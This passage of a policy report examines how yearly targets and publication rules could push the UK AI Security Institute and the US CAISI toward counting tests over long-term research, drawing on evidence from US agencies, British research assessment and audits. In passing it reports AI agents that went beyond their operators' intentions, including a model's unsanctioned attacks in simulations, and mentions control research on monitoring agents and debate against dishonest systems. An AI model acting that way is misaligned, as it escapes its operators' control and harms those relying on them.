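In this model, a little pressure does little harm. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 increases the value of testing by 18% and reduces total value by only 2%. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases the value of testing by just 6% and reduces total value by almost another 6%. With these invented numbers, the model is a better argument against strong targets than against publishing figures at all.

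### When research improves later tests

Some research makes later tests better, although the example treats research and testing as separate. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, AISI staff developed AgentHarm, a set of tasks for checking whether AI agents refuse harmful requests, and published it at a machine learning conference in 2025. AISI now uses it to test models' safeguards before release. A director who had moved those researchers onto routine testing in 2024 would have raised that year's test count but made later tests worse.

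To include this effect, suppose that research also adds 5√r to the value of next year's tests. The best split is then about 31 units for testing and 69 for research. A director who considers only this year's count and the direct value of research will still choose 80–20, and the loss will be 13% instead of 5%.

If the director also expected credit for next year's tests, the loss would be much smaller, at 2%. The doubled weight on testing would then apply to those later tests too, which would make research more attractive, and the director would choose a 50–50 split.

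The damage depends partly on how long directors expect to stay, and both institutes changed leaders during 2026. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula supports a stronger reward for measured work when that work and long-horizon research help each other. But a director who may leave before the next report has little to gain from better tests in two years.

### What yearly goals did to American research agencies

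In the first half of 1998, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held workshops on how agencies were applying the 1993 Results Act to research. Ten agencies took part in one of the workshops, including NIST, which would later house CAISI.

According to the National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999), federal agencies broadly agreed that numbers alone could not capture the practical results of basic research. Those with specific long-term goals had mostly broken them into milestones reachable within two years. Their performance plans also tended to emphasise short-term applied research. Some participants feared that this would draw money away from long-term research, which was hard to measure against annual milestones.

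The basic difficulty was that a discovery's benefits can take 50 years or more to arrive. The National Academies' *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* (2001) gives the example of a search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature. In the first year, the agency might only ask for proposals and fund the best ones, so a reviewer who looked only at scientific results would judge that year a failure. Findings would begin to appear in the middle years. The programme might eventually show that no such material can exist, a valuable result because it would save others from a hopeless search.

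*Are New Accountability Rules Bad for Science?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how agencies responded to this problem in different ways. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, drafted plans that counted publications and students trained. Its senior managers worried that the counts would push staff towards quantity over quality, so they described acceptable and unacceptable results in words instead. Managers at the Agricultural Research Service rejected a draft that relied heavily on similar counts, but replaced it with technical milestones due within two years. Staff admitted that the milestones covered only some of their work. NASA set a goal of producing 4% of the year's most important science stories, as chosen by the magazine *Science News*.

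The two-year milestones were probably the most likely of these to crowd out research. Scientists whose work appeared in the plan had deadlines, which gave them a stronger claim on shared equipment and staff than other scientists had. This is an inference from how the plans worked, since the article does not report how the scientists' time changed.

Congress made compliance harder by giving agencies conflicting instructions. Government Executive's *Science agencies get mixed signals on Results Act* reports two cases from the academies' 2001 study. One agency linked its performance report more closely to its budget, and a congressional committee told it to go back to the old format. Another agency was told to abandon the old format and improve the link. Earlier, the federal weather and ocean agency had organised its 1995 budget request around its goals. A Senate committee sent the request back,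 so staff began preparing two versions.

Agencies also had to write detailed plans before they had recent results from their existing programmes. This paperwork took time that scientists and managers could have spent on research. The academies' committee thought the Act might not be worth the effort unless Congress found the reports useful in setting budgets.

None of this proves that the Act moved money away from long-term research. The participants in 1998 feared that it would, and managers blocked some of the measures most likely to cause this. They could do so partly because the Act had weak sanctions and let agencies describe success in words. AISI or CAISI might have less freedom if a minister or Congress tied their budgets to a numerical target.

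The academies also rejected the idea that long-term research should be exempt from scrutiny. The committee's chairman, Phillip Griffiths, called it a "widespread myth" that basic research can't be usefully evaluated on a regular basis, according to AIP's *Measuring Basic Research* (1999). The committee recommended regular review by experts and users of the research. It also accepted that agencies could measure applied research by its progress towards practical results, and much of an AI safety institute's work is applied.

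### Efficiency scores at the Environmental Protection Agency

The White House budget office used the Program Assessment Rating Tool to assess whether each research programme had become more efficient at achieving its goals over the past year. It urged agencies to demonstrate this with outcome-based measures. For a research programme at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the outcome might be cleaner air or lives saved.

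EPA struggled to comply and asked the National Academies for help in 2006. Their 2008 report, *Evaluating Research Efficiency in EPA*, called efficiency measures based on final outcomes "neither achievable nor valid" for research. The final outcome of research is usually unpredictable and dependent on what other people do, and it may come long after the work ends. A study of a pollutant, for example, saves no lives until a regulator limits the pollutant and factories obey. No federal agency had found a way to measure research efficiency by such outcomes. Every measure the committee examined was based on how agencies managed research, such as how much they spent or how many papers they published.

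The committee distinguished process efficiency from investment efficiency. Process efficiency is how well an agency carries out its work. It can be measured reasonably well with numbers such as the average cost of a laboratory analysis or the time it takes to assess a contaminated site. Investment efficiency is whether the agency has chosen the right research and is doing it well. The committee concluded that assessing this requires expert judgement.

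An agency could improve its process efficiency every year while studying the wrong things. At an AI safety institute, process efficiency would include the cost per test and the number of days from access to report. Investment efficiency would include whether to spend the next £5 million on cyber tests or on alignment. Requiring efficiency gains every year would probably favour testing, because better software can make each test cheaper, whereas nobody knows how much a proof about the honesty of future AI systems should cost.

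The budget office applied its rules unevenly, rejecting some measures from EPA, including publications per full-time employee, that it accepted from other agencies. It also encouraged EPA to track research with earned value management, which compares work completed with planned costs and dates. Construction managers often use this technique, but no other agency had used it to measure basic research. The committee warned that an Ineffective rating could seriously harm a programme. A research manager could therefore suffer for choosing an honest measure that a particular examiner disliked.

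The academies found a useful compromise they called intermediate outcomes, such as a scientific assessment that reaches regulators in time for a scheduled decision. The equivalent for AISI might be a finding that reaches a developer before a model's launch. This is a better measure than a count of tests, but it still favours testing, since most alignment research is not tied to a launch date.

### What longer funding did for biologists

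The best numerical evidence that longer horizons help research comes from academic biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared scientists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, usually appointed investigators for five years and renewed them at least once. It let them change direction, and its first review was fairly forgiving. Those who lost their place kept their funding for another two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gave three-year grants for specific projects and was less tolerant of failure at renewal.

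The biologist Mario Capecchi's experience shows what could go wrong with the second approach. In 1980 NIH reviewers liked two of the projects in his grant application but advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it was almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel prize for the research in 2007. Capecchi said his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time.

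The study covered 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 winners of early-career prizes in similar fields, who still had to compete for grants from NIH and other funders. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the institute's scientists before the appointments, for instance in NIH funding and number of highly cited papers.

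By this comparison, Howard Hughes funding increased the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also changed topics more and worked on newer ones. They produced 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that were cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work. They took this as a sign of greater risk-taking. But total output rose by 39%, so the share of papers that flopped may hardly have changed.

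The numbers probably overstate the effect of a longer horizon by itself. Howard Hughes chose its investigators for their promise, and its judges, who read their plans closely, may have recognised talent that the study's data did not capture. Its investigators also had generous research budgets, and their new status may have attracted citations and better students. Even if all these explanations were ruled out, the study could not show how much the longer funding contributed, because it evaluated freedom, feedback, patience and money as a package.

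These findings may not apply to civil servants. The subjects were elite university scientists who chose their own questions. No developer was waiting for test results from them, and neither funder had to meet the kind of target a minister might set for AISI. The study also measured success by citations, which are a proxy for good science.

Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of corporate laboratories, a setting a little closer to a managed institute. It found that more long-term incentive pay for laboratory heads was associated with more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no apparent difference. This doesn't prove that the pay caused the better patents, since companies that value research may choose such pay.

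These studies support protecting some long projects, but not leaving researchers alone indefinitely. Howard Hughes scientists faced demanding reviews, and the second depended much more on their results than the first. They could submit only their five best papers from the past five years, so they had little to gain from producing dozens of minor ones.

### What the institutes could lose

AISI's work has very different timescales. Its testing teams often work to developers' deadlines, and its research agenda refers to "time-bound" testing before release. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 lasted four days. AISI's staff can postpone work on a proof, but a developer is unlikely to postpone a launch so that they can finish it. Testing can therefore displace research even without a performance target, and a target would make this more likely.

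The alignment team has some of the longest projects. One aim is to find mathematical guarantees that an AI system will be honest if its training has run its full course. One possible method is to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge. A known problem is that a dishonest system could quickly build a false argument so complicated that an honest system would need an impractically long time to refute it. The team could spend a year on this problem, rule out several solutions and have nothing to add to a count of achievements.

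Other research could pay off sooner. The science of evaluations team checks AISI's own methods and tries to predict what new models will be able to do before anyone tests them. The control team builds realistic copies of AI companies' software systems to study whether monitoring can stop an AI agent from doing harm. Both projects could improve tests within a year or two. The worked example suggests that a far-sighted director would protect this sort of research, while a director with one year to show results might cut it.

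AISI also funds research elsewhere. Its Alignment Project had more than £27 million for about 60 projects in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, which averages roughly £450,000 per project. AISI offers up to £1 million per project, along with computing and advice from its alignment researchers. A separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

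Grants may be safer than in-house research, because the money is already committed and AISI cannot reassign a university mathematician to cyber testing. The advice from AISI's own researchers is less secure, since AISI could move them to testing when a big model arrives. But grants are also easy to count. With £27 million, AISI could make 27 grants of £1 million or 135 of £200,000, and the 135 smaller grants would look more productive in an annual report.

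AISI does not appear to have published how it divides its £66 million a year between testing, research and grants, so an outsider would struggle to notice a gradual shift between them. How it will divide the October money, which Ingham put at £120 million, is also unclear. The institute faces some pressure to show quick results. In the same month, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

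CAISI, with about $15 million for 2026, has less spare capacity to meet a target, and moving even a few people would noticeably affect its other work. Most of its known duties, such as evaluating foreign models, are also short-term. If it had to report a count of evaluations, the main harm might therefore be long projects that it never starts, which a before-and-after comparison would miss.

As a partial defence, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people and setting strong rewards only for those with measurable tasks. AISI already has separate teams for testing and alignment. A target for the testing team might do little harm to research if the alignment team had its own budget and nobody could borrow its staff. Separation would have a drawback, though, because testers often discover the problems that researchers need to study. It would also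 do little to protect research if the director could still assign the next ten hires to testing.

### When more testing would be the right choice

Rapid progress in AI is a good reason to spend more time on tests, even at the expense of research. A long project on the weaknesses of one generation of models can become irrelevant before it ends. AISI's research agenda says that evaluators had to "radically adapt" their methods over two years because models improved so quickly. But a finding about a new model can be useful within days if the developer fixes the problem before launch.

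The time available to act on a warning is also getting shorter. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, a model with a similar ability might be freely available between May and August. Companies defending their networks would benefit much more from a rough warning in February than from an excellent study in December.

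The worked example supports this argument if testing really has become more valuable. If its true value doubled, the 80–20 split would be correct, and a director who kept to 50–50 out of loyalty to research would lose about 5% of the possible value, the same percentage that the other director lost by trying to raise the count.

But rapid progress also makes some slow research more urgent. If AISI is right to doubt that today's safety methods will work on far more capable systems, research on overseeing those systems has to begin well before they arrive. Rapid progress is therefore a much stronger argument against ten-year projects and studies tied to a single model than against research in general.

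A shift toward testing is distorted when it follows a change in what gets reported rather than a change in the value of the work. In the 80–20 case that the count produced, one more unit of research would have been worth twice as much as one more unit of testing. A real institute can't calculate this, but its staff could compare what the last few added tests found with what the paused projects were likely to discover. The shift was probably right if the extra tests led to important fixes, and probably wrong if they confirmed that several minor models were unremarkable.

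The timing of a staff move would be another clue to whether a reporting target caused it. Suppose AISI moved five alignment researchers to cyber testing in February. Few people would object if a developer had just offered a much more capable model and the researchers returned to their projects after testing it. It would look worse if they spent March testing small models that had been available since the autumn, AISI reached its testing target on 30 March, and nobody had set a date for their return.

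## How reporting cycles could change what is published

A reporting deadline could change what an institute publishes even if it doesn't change the research. Staff might rush a result out before the reporting year closes, or hold it for the next one (timing). Managers might give the most space to results that are favourable or easy to count (selection). Officials might choose or replace indicators to make the year's results look better (framing). None of these effects requires anyone to write anything false. The evidence for them comes from universities and government departments, so applying it to AISI and CAISI is an inference.

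### What deadlines did to British research papers

Every few years, expert panels grade the research of British universities, and the grades affect each university's funding and reputation. The exercise has been called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) since the 2014 round. In the rounds from 1996 to 2014, each researcher normally submitted four pieces of work from a fixed period.

In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (2023), Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues studied 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. Work published just before a research evaluation deadline received substantially fewer citations than work published just after. It also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, whose articles are cited less on average. Both measures rose abruptly once each deadline had passed.

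Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* reports that the study covered four deadlines. Before each one, researchers published more papers, and journals were more likely to retract those papers later. The same researchers published at a steadier rate in years they spent abroad, which makes it less likely that the pattern was just the natural rhythm of research.

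In an earlier version of the work, *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication*, Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues used about 400,000 outputs that universities had submitted to the 2008 and 2014 rounds. The number published in the year before the 2008 round's deadline was 35% higher than in the year after. By 2016, papers from the year before the deadline had 12% fewer citations than papers from 2008, despite having been out longer. The rush was greatest for books and in slow fields such as history. It was also greater in departments that depended less on REF money, so funding alone probably doesn't explain it.

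*In response* (Hill, 2018) disputed this reading of the early results. Hill was head of research policy at the funding council for English universities, one of the bodies behind the REF, so he had an interest in the answer, but his objection was good. Universities decided in 2007 which of that year's papers to submit, when the papers had hardly any citations. They decided on the 2008 papers in 2013, when they could see which ones other researchers had cited. The 2008 papers in the data would therefore have more citations than the 2007 papers even if the research was equally good in both years.

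Groen-Xu and colleagues replied that authors know a journal's impact factor from the start, so a lack of citation data couldn't explain why the earlier papers were in weaker journals. That answer is incomplete, because papers chosen for their citations would also tend to come from stronger journals. The 2023 article gives a better answer. It covers 3.6 million publications, far more than universities ever submitted, so the pattern cannot come only from which papers they chose to submit.

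Some of what looks like a rush to publish before an assessment may be a preference for submitting recent work. In *Evolving Document Patterns in UK Research Assessment Cycles*, Adams, Gurney and colleagues (2020) examined 921,254 outputs that researchers submitted over five rounds. In the 1996 round, twice as many dated from 1995 as from 1992. By 2014, the tilt towards recent work had disappeared in science and engineering but not in the social sciences and humanities. Adams and colleagues think scientists began submitting older papers once citation data showed which ones were well cited.

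Deadlines probably cause some rushing, but how much is uncertain and varies by field. Groen-Xu told her university that a five-yearly evaluation may matter less in a fast field such as computer science. A yearly evaluation might hardly affect AISI's testing teams, which can finish a round of tests in days. The alignment team would be more like the historians, because its projects last longer than the cycle.

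There is less direct evidence of researchers holding results back, but the REF gave them a reason to do it. Someone with four strong papers gained nothing from publishing a fifth until the next period began. Similarly, an institute that reached its annual target in February could hold a finished evaluation until the new reporting year began in April. That delay could do more harm than a two-month delay to a history book, because a late warning about a model that people are already using could leave companies exposed to attack in the meantime.

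### Choosing what to show

Researchers also changed the kind of work they submitted. Between 1996 and 2008, conference papers fell from 31% to 2% of engineers' submissions, while journal articles rose from 57% to 95%. Yet Adams and colleagues found that no panel had ever published a preference for journals.

Universities also seem to have given more weight to a journal's prestige than to a paper's own citation record. In 2008 they submitted 740 different papers from *Nature*, and more than 100 of these had less than a quarter of the average citations for their volume. Adams and colleagues checked a sample and found that some of the authors had more highly cited papers elsewhere.

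A more recent example comes from business schools, many of which judge staff by lists that grade academic journals. Brooks and Farkas (2026), in *Chasing ratings, losing impact*, analysed publications from 2006 to 2022 and found that researchers in Britain and Australia published unusually often in journals with little influence for their grade. On average, these articles suited the journal less well and received fewer citations. The pattern was stronger among early-career researchers, who presumably had the most to gain from a quick success.

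The directors of an AI safety institute could respond the same way without a minister's instruction. If they thought papers in famous journals impressed the Treasury, they might lead the annual report with one and leave out less prestigious research. They could defend each choice, but a reader would get a poor picture of how the institute had spent its money.

### What auditors found in government reports

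American and British auditors have spent more than two decades checking whether performance reports give readers enough information to judge the figures. They mostly found gaps and vague wording, which were much more common than lies.

In the United States, a law passed in 2000 required agencies to assess how complete and reliable their performance data were. GAO's *Performance Reporting* found that only five of 24 large agencies did so in the letters that accompanied their fiscal year 2000 reports, though the others discussed data quality to some extent elsewhere. The 2010 overhaul of the Results Act was more specific, requiring agencies to explain, for each priority goal, how they checked their data, where the data came from, how accurate the data needed to be, what limitations the data had and how the agency would make up for them. In 2015 GAO looked at 23 such goals in six agencies and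 found the full explanation in the agencies' own plans and reports for only three, all at Homeland Security.

Without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether a figure is wrong. British auditors went further and examined the systems that produced the figures. In *Public Service Agreements*, Bryant, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported on 64 data systems for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. Departments were not yet collecting the promised data for 13 of them, and another 20 had weaknesses. For about 40% of the systems, departments could have explained known limitations more clearly. Some departments described a target as "on-course" when they had no data, and they did not always explain the basis for that judgement.

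The systems improved over time. According to the National Audit Office's *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010), 58% of those behind the last set of agreements were fit for purpose, up from 30% for targets set five years earlier. Another 10% were not fit for purpose, and the rest needed strengthening. This is fair evidence that repeated outside checks work, although the auditors were partly measuring the success of their own advice.

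The auditors thought the basis for claiming success was still unclear or contestable for 36% of indicators, partly because the Treasury had moved away from firm targets. In the 1998 agreements, 55% of the targets set a specific level to reach by a specific date, but by 2007 only 26% of the indicators did. The National Audit Office saw advantages in this, because departments no longer had to invent a number where the research was too weak to support one. But without a number, a department has more freedom to decide afterwards what counts as success. For AISI, a softer mandate would probably reduce the temptation to game a count but make it easier to frame results favourably.

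### When the goals change partway through

Replacing a goal makes it especially hard to judge a year's work. Bryant and colleagues found departments that left older targets out of their reports, or said only that newer targets had replaced them, even though the older ones were still in force. Readers could not tell how much progress a department had made since it first set a target. In three cases, departments said they would not report on a target and would instead work on data for its successor.

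From April to December 2025, DSIT had three priority outcomes: driving economic growth, improving the performance and productivity of government, and empowering citizens. In December its new ministers replaced these with the four outcomes in its annual report. The report measures the department's performance in 2025–26 against the new set, which applied for only about the last four months of that year. The original three were in the delivery plan that DSIT never published.

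There is no sign that anyone made the change to hide a failure. New ministers are entitled to set new priorities, and DSIT listed the old outcomes, gave the dates and disclosed that the plan was unpublished. The change may even have helped AISI, because none of the original headings mentioned safety and one of the new ones, "technology you can trust", covers it. Still, a member of Parliament cannot compare what the department planned in April 2025 with what it had done by March 2026.

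AISI's move to the Cabinet Office could bring a third set of outcomes in less than two years. The National Audit Office found that data tended to improve when departments kept the same system from one spending review to the next, while new systems started with the same problems as the old ones. If each new minister chooses new indicators for AISI, no indicator may last long enough for anyone to find out whether it works.

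### What the institutes publish and withhold

AISI already selects what it publishes, for reasons unrelated to targets. When it set out its approach to testing in early 2024, it planned to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate results. It also planned to publish only some of its findings, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. These limits are sensible given the risk of helping attackers.

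AISI publishes at different levels of detail. Its Frontier AI Trends Report combines results from many models, so readers learn how quickly abilities are growing but much less about any one developer. Other publications name the model. Although AISI depends on voluntary access, some of these include results that were surely unwelcome to developers, such as the September finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

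CAISI's best-known public work is about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI could evaluate them without DeepSeek's cooperation because they are open-weight. Since June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, outsiders have had little information about its work.

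A reporting mandate would therefore apply to bodies that already withhold a lot of what they know. If AISI published only good news in March, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the reason was the annual report, a security concern or a developer's request.

### A yearly comparison with Chinese AI

The yearly comparison with foreign adversaries' AI in the AI Security and Innovation Act could influence what CAISI tests. A fair comparison requires running the same tests under similar conditions on models of about the same age. CAISI's small staff would have to reserve time for this every year before the report was due. The deadline would make it urgent to test a Chinese model released shortly before the report was due, but not one released a week after it.

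The comparison would also favour tests that produce a score for each country. Coding and hacking ability are easy to present this way. It is harder to score countries using research on whether people can reliably monitor an AI agent, because a good monitoring method would be useful for models from anywhere. A weakness in an American model's safeguards would also have no obvious place in a comparison of capabilities.

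The director would have a lot of freedom in presenting the result. Under the US House of Representatives text, the centre must assess how the two sides differ on "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones", and the director decides what those are. A director could choose milestones that showed a wide American lead to reassure Congress, or a narrow one to seek a larger budget, and either report could be accurate. The reported gap would also depend on which models the centre compared, including whether it counted unreleased American systems.

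Congress would still find the comparison useful, since companies with something to sell are a poor source on Chinese AI. A yearly reporting requirement would give CAISI a reason to continue work it has done well. If the director set the milestones in advance and kept most of them for several years, it would be much harder to choose a convenient result, though AI models might soon become too capable for the tests to measure.

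### Whose consent publication would need

The bills would also limit what the centre could reveal about American companies. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, nobody could make public any information a developer had shared for the centre's testing and other duties unless the developer agreed. The US Senate bill, S. 3952, has a similar clause but allows the director to release combined information that does not identify anyone.

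| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Senate bill, S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause protects | Information that developers share with the centre for its work | Whatever the contributing company considers confidential |
| Freedom of information requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publication | Only with the developer's consent | Combined, anonymous information, if the director sees fit |
| Other restriction | No government may use the information to regulate the developer's related activity | Only the company and the centre may have access to the confidential material |

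These clauses exist because a company that expected its secrets to appear in a public report would probably stop cooperating. Test results that stay private can still lead to a fix. The House text would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so unpublished findings could also influence policy.

The reach of the House clause is less clear. Another paragraph allows the director to publish any evaluation of a model. Test results are the centre's own work, but if the developer supplied an unreleased model, its lawyers could argue that the results reveal information it had shared. A cautious director would ask for the developer's consent before publishing. Publication would be safer if the centre had tested the model through the same public service as any other customer.

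The rule would affect Chinese and American models differently. A Chinese company whose model anyone can download has shared nothing privately with the centre, so the centre could publish its findings without the company's consent. An American company could block some of the most revealing results, such as those from pre-release tests. Over several years, the public record might contain many more flaws in Chinese models than in American ones, even if the centre tested both equally thoroughly.

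Requiring developers' consent to publish could also distort the record on American models. Suppose the centre tests ten unreleased models, and the safeguards hold in six and fail in four. The developers agree to publish all six good results but only one of the bad ones. Every published result would be correct, but readers would see a failure rate of 14% (one in seven) when the true rate was 40%. Developers might be more open than this, since some of their own safety documents have included vulnerabilities that AISI found, but the developers chose which ones to include.

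### Why a total is the easiest thing to report

A director who has to report by a fixed date, and needs permission to publish details, will tend to report totals. Suppose the draft of CAISI's annual report describes a serious weakness in one company's model. The company's lawyers want to see the passage, security officials want to remove the method, and the report is due in two weeks. A sentence saying that the centre tested 12 models and found 40 vulnerabilities would need much less negotiation, so it would probably stay in the final version, while the description of the weakness might be cut.

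The Senate bill's exception for anonymous information would have a similar effect. Only a few American companies develop the most advanced models, so very little detail is needed to identify one. The centre could report that four of 12 models had failed a test without identifying a company, but if it added that all four came from the same developer, or that the failures involved a feature only one company offers, readers could guess the name. The director would have to remove such details, even though they make the finding useful.

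DSIT's sentence about AISI testing more than 30 advanced models is this kind of total. There is no evidence that confidentiality was the reason, and annual reports for large departments are usually brief about small units. But a similar sentence would pass every check under either bill, and Congress could receive one each year without learning whether the centre had found anything alarming.

### What a fixed date can force into the open

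The best argument for a fixed reporting cycle is that ministers and developers cannot easily postpone a report. Without a set date, officials can keep delaying bad news. For example, the White House budget office under several administrations did not regularly publish updates on progress toward goals shared between agencies. GAO found that this made it difficult to determine what the government had achieved by the end of a four-year period. After GAO recommended consistent reporting, the office published quarterly updates from April 2023 to April 2024, and a law passed in 2024 requires a report at the end of each four-year period.

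DSIT's change of goals also supports this argument. The public can read about the three abandoned outcomes and the unpublished plan because the department had to present an annual report to Parliament. An institute that published only when it had something to announce would have had little reason to mention them.

CAISI might benefit even more. If the House bill had been law when the administration stopped the centre's publications in June 2026, the commerce secretary would still have had to send Congress the yearly report, including its review of new AI capabilities. The bill does not require anyone to publish that report, but members of Congress could have asked about it.

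A reporting deadline guarantees that an agency will publish something, but not that the report will be complete. Even under the detailed requirements of the 2010 law, agencies did not publish complete reports until auditors had asked repeatedly. In 2015, GAO recommended that the Agriculture Department explain the quality of the data behind its priority goals. The department posted a full explanation in September 2022, after regular reminders.

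## Other ways to hold the institutes to account

AISI and CAISI would need outside scrutiny even without performance targets. They spend public money on work that outsiders mostly can't see, they rely on the goodwill of the companies whose models they test, and people move between the institutes and those companies. Several ways of checking public bodies depend less on yearly counts, but none has a long record at an AI safety institute, and staff could game all of them to some extent.

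### Money, goodwill and borrowed staff

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised the British institute steady funding for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". The paper did not explain how the institute should demonstrate this or who would decide.

The paper also envisaged AI companies lending staff to the institute, which made sense because few people outside the companies knew how the best models worked. But a tester on loan from a developer expects to go back, and a permanent employee may hope to work there one day. Either might give the developer the benefit of the doubt over a borderline result without being dishonest. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a House of Lords committee wanted stronger governance and transparency at the institute to guard against regulatory capture, in which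 a public body comes to serve the industry it should be checking.

AISI is not known to have softened a finding to please a developer, and its September report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that it will publish unwelcome findings. But if it did soften one, only its own staff and the developer's might know. Outsiders also depend on AISI to admit its own mistakes. In September, Narayan told MPs about AI agents that had gone beyond their operators' intentions. He named three organisations that had reported such incidents, including AISI.

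### What expert reviewers can judge

In expert review, independent specialists and users of the results periodically judge a whole research programme. In 1999, the National Academies recommended expert review, in place of yearly counts of practical benefits, as the most effective way to evaluate federal research. They wanted reviewers to consider quality, relevance and leadership.

Quality means how good the work is compared with other work in the field, which only specialists can judge. Relevance means whether the research serves the agency's mission, so the panel includes potential users and experts from related fields. Leadership means whether the work is at the forefront of science, which an international panel judges by comparing countries.

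The academies thought these qualities were good predictors of eventual usefulness, even when nobody could foresee the use. Their example is research on atomic structure before the Second World War. A reviewer at the time could have recognized it as excellent physics without foreseeing that it would contribute to GPS.

Specialists could read the full records of a few AISI tests and decide whether they supported the published results. Staff at the National Cyber Security Centre and at AI companies could say whether warnings had reached them in time to be useful. An international panel could compare AISI's methods with those of CAISI and METR. Parliament would learn far more from these reviews than from the number of models tested, though the reviews would take a lot of staff time.

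To limit that burden, the academies suggested occasional full reviews with minor updates each year, because quality, relevance and leadership usually change slowly. That schedule suits alignment research better than testing. For example, a review of AISI's cyber work done in summer 2026 would have been out of date by December.

A relevance review also takes the agency's mission as given, leaving Congress and the president to decide whether that mission is right. Slides that NIST staff prepared for an advisory committee in March 2026 list five focus areas for CAISI, including supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. A panel that judged CAISI against this list would probably value its work on Chinese models highly. It might see less point in research on controlling AI agents, except where that research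 helped companies use AI securely.

### The panels that assess NIST

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already pays for expert review of its laboratories under an annual contract with the National Academies. For fiscal year 2024, the Academies examined three divisions of the Information Technology Laboratory, covering applied cybersecurity, computer security and mathematics. Panel members toured the laboratory and talked to researchers one to one. They had to compare the research with similar work abroad and decide whether it was enough to meet the laboratory's objectives.

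The National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions* (2025) found that the laboratory it reviewed had impressive results but seemed to need a more structured strategic plan. A count of outputs would have missed this, because a laboratory can produce good work without a clear method for choosing what to work on. The report also has a chapter on how the laboratory responded to earlier panels, which makes it harder for managers to ignore reviewers' advice.

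NIST has a lot of influence over these reviews. It requests and pays for them, and it asked for the broad criteria that the National Academies used. NIST staff also write the technical reports that the panel reads and give the presentations and demonstrations. A manager could present only the best projects unless the panel asked about others. The panel's private conversations with researchers offer some protection, and its criticism of the strategic plan suggests that paying for a review does not guarantee NIST a favorable one. Letting the panel choose which projects to examine would be an easy improvement.

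The reviews are infrequent. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions of the Information Technology Laboratory* covered fiscal year 2021, and the laboratory's next review came three years later, which is about as long as AISI has existed.

No National Academies panel appears to have reviewed CAISI. NIST could probably arrange a review without new legislation, since the National Academies' programme of NIST assessments is still running. *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) covers NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory. Reviewers would need permission to see what developers had shared with CAISI in confidence.

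### Finding reviewers without ties to developers

The academies advised agencies to balance expertise against independence when choosing reviewers. This is hard in AI safety because many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them.

University researchers who could review AISI may have ties to it through its research grants, which OpenAI partly funds. A grant holder might worry that a harsh review would jeopardize the next grant, and a rejected applicant might hold a grudge. The field is small enough that excluding both groups would remove many of the obvious reviewers.

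NIST's panels include people with business interests too. Philip Neches, who chaired an earlier panel on the Information Technology Laboratory, is a venture partner who advises and invests in young technology companies, according to his National Academies biography. Nothing suggests that this biased the review, and he was presumably chosen partly for his experience as the founder of a database company. But a reviewer who had invested in an AI developer would have a direct financial interest in what an institute published about that developer's models.

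An institute could avoid some of these conflicts by using a panel mostly of people from other fields. A statistician can tell whether a test had enough runs to support its conclusion, and a specialist in biological weapons can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make one. Two or three AI experts could explain the rest after declaring their interests. Staff from other countries' institutes would also be useful, although they might be too lenient with AISI if they expected it to review them next.

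AISI had an external advisory board when it opened in 2023, but advisers who help shape a programme are in a poor position to judge it. A separate body should appoint reviewers and publish their report.

### What auditors could check

Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether a public body has used its money economically, efficiently and effectively, but it cannot question the merits of government policy. An audit of AISI could follow a sample of findings from discovery to repair, checking when AISI got access to the model, when it warned the developer and whether anyone tested the repair. It could also compare staff time sheets with the annual report to find out, for instance, if 17 of 30 reported "evaluations" were quick ones.

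Auditors would need to hire AI specialists, and an audit would take up staff time that could go to testing models. The institute could also prepare for an audit by improving its paperwork instead of its tests. Still, repeated audits seem to have improved the data behind Britain's Public Service Agreements. No value-for-money study of AISI appears to exist.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has an inspector general who can investigate waste and misconduct. Inspectors general are most useful when someone may be hiding something, as in Phoenix, though years of earlier reports had not ended the scheduling failures in veterans' care. They are also vulnerable to the White House, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

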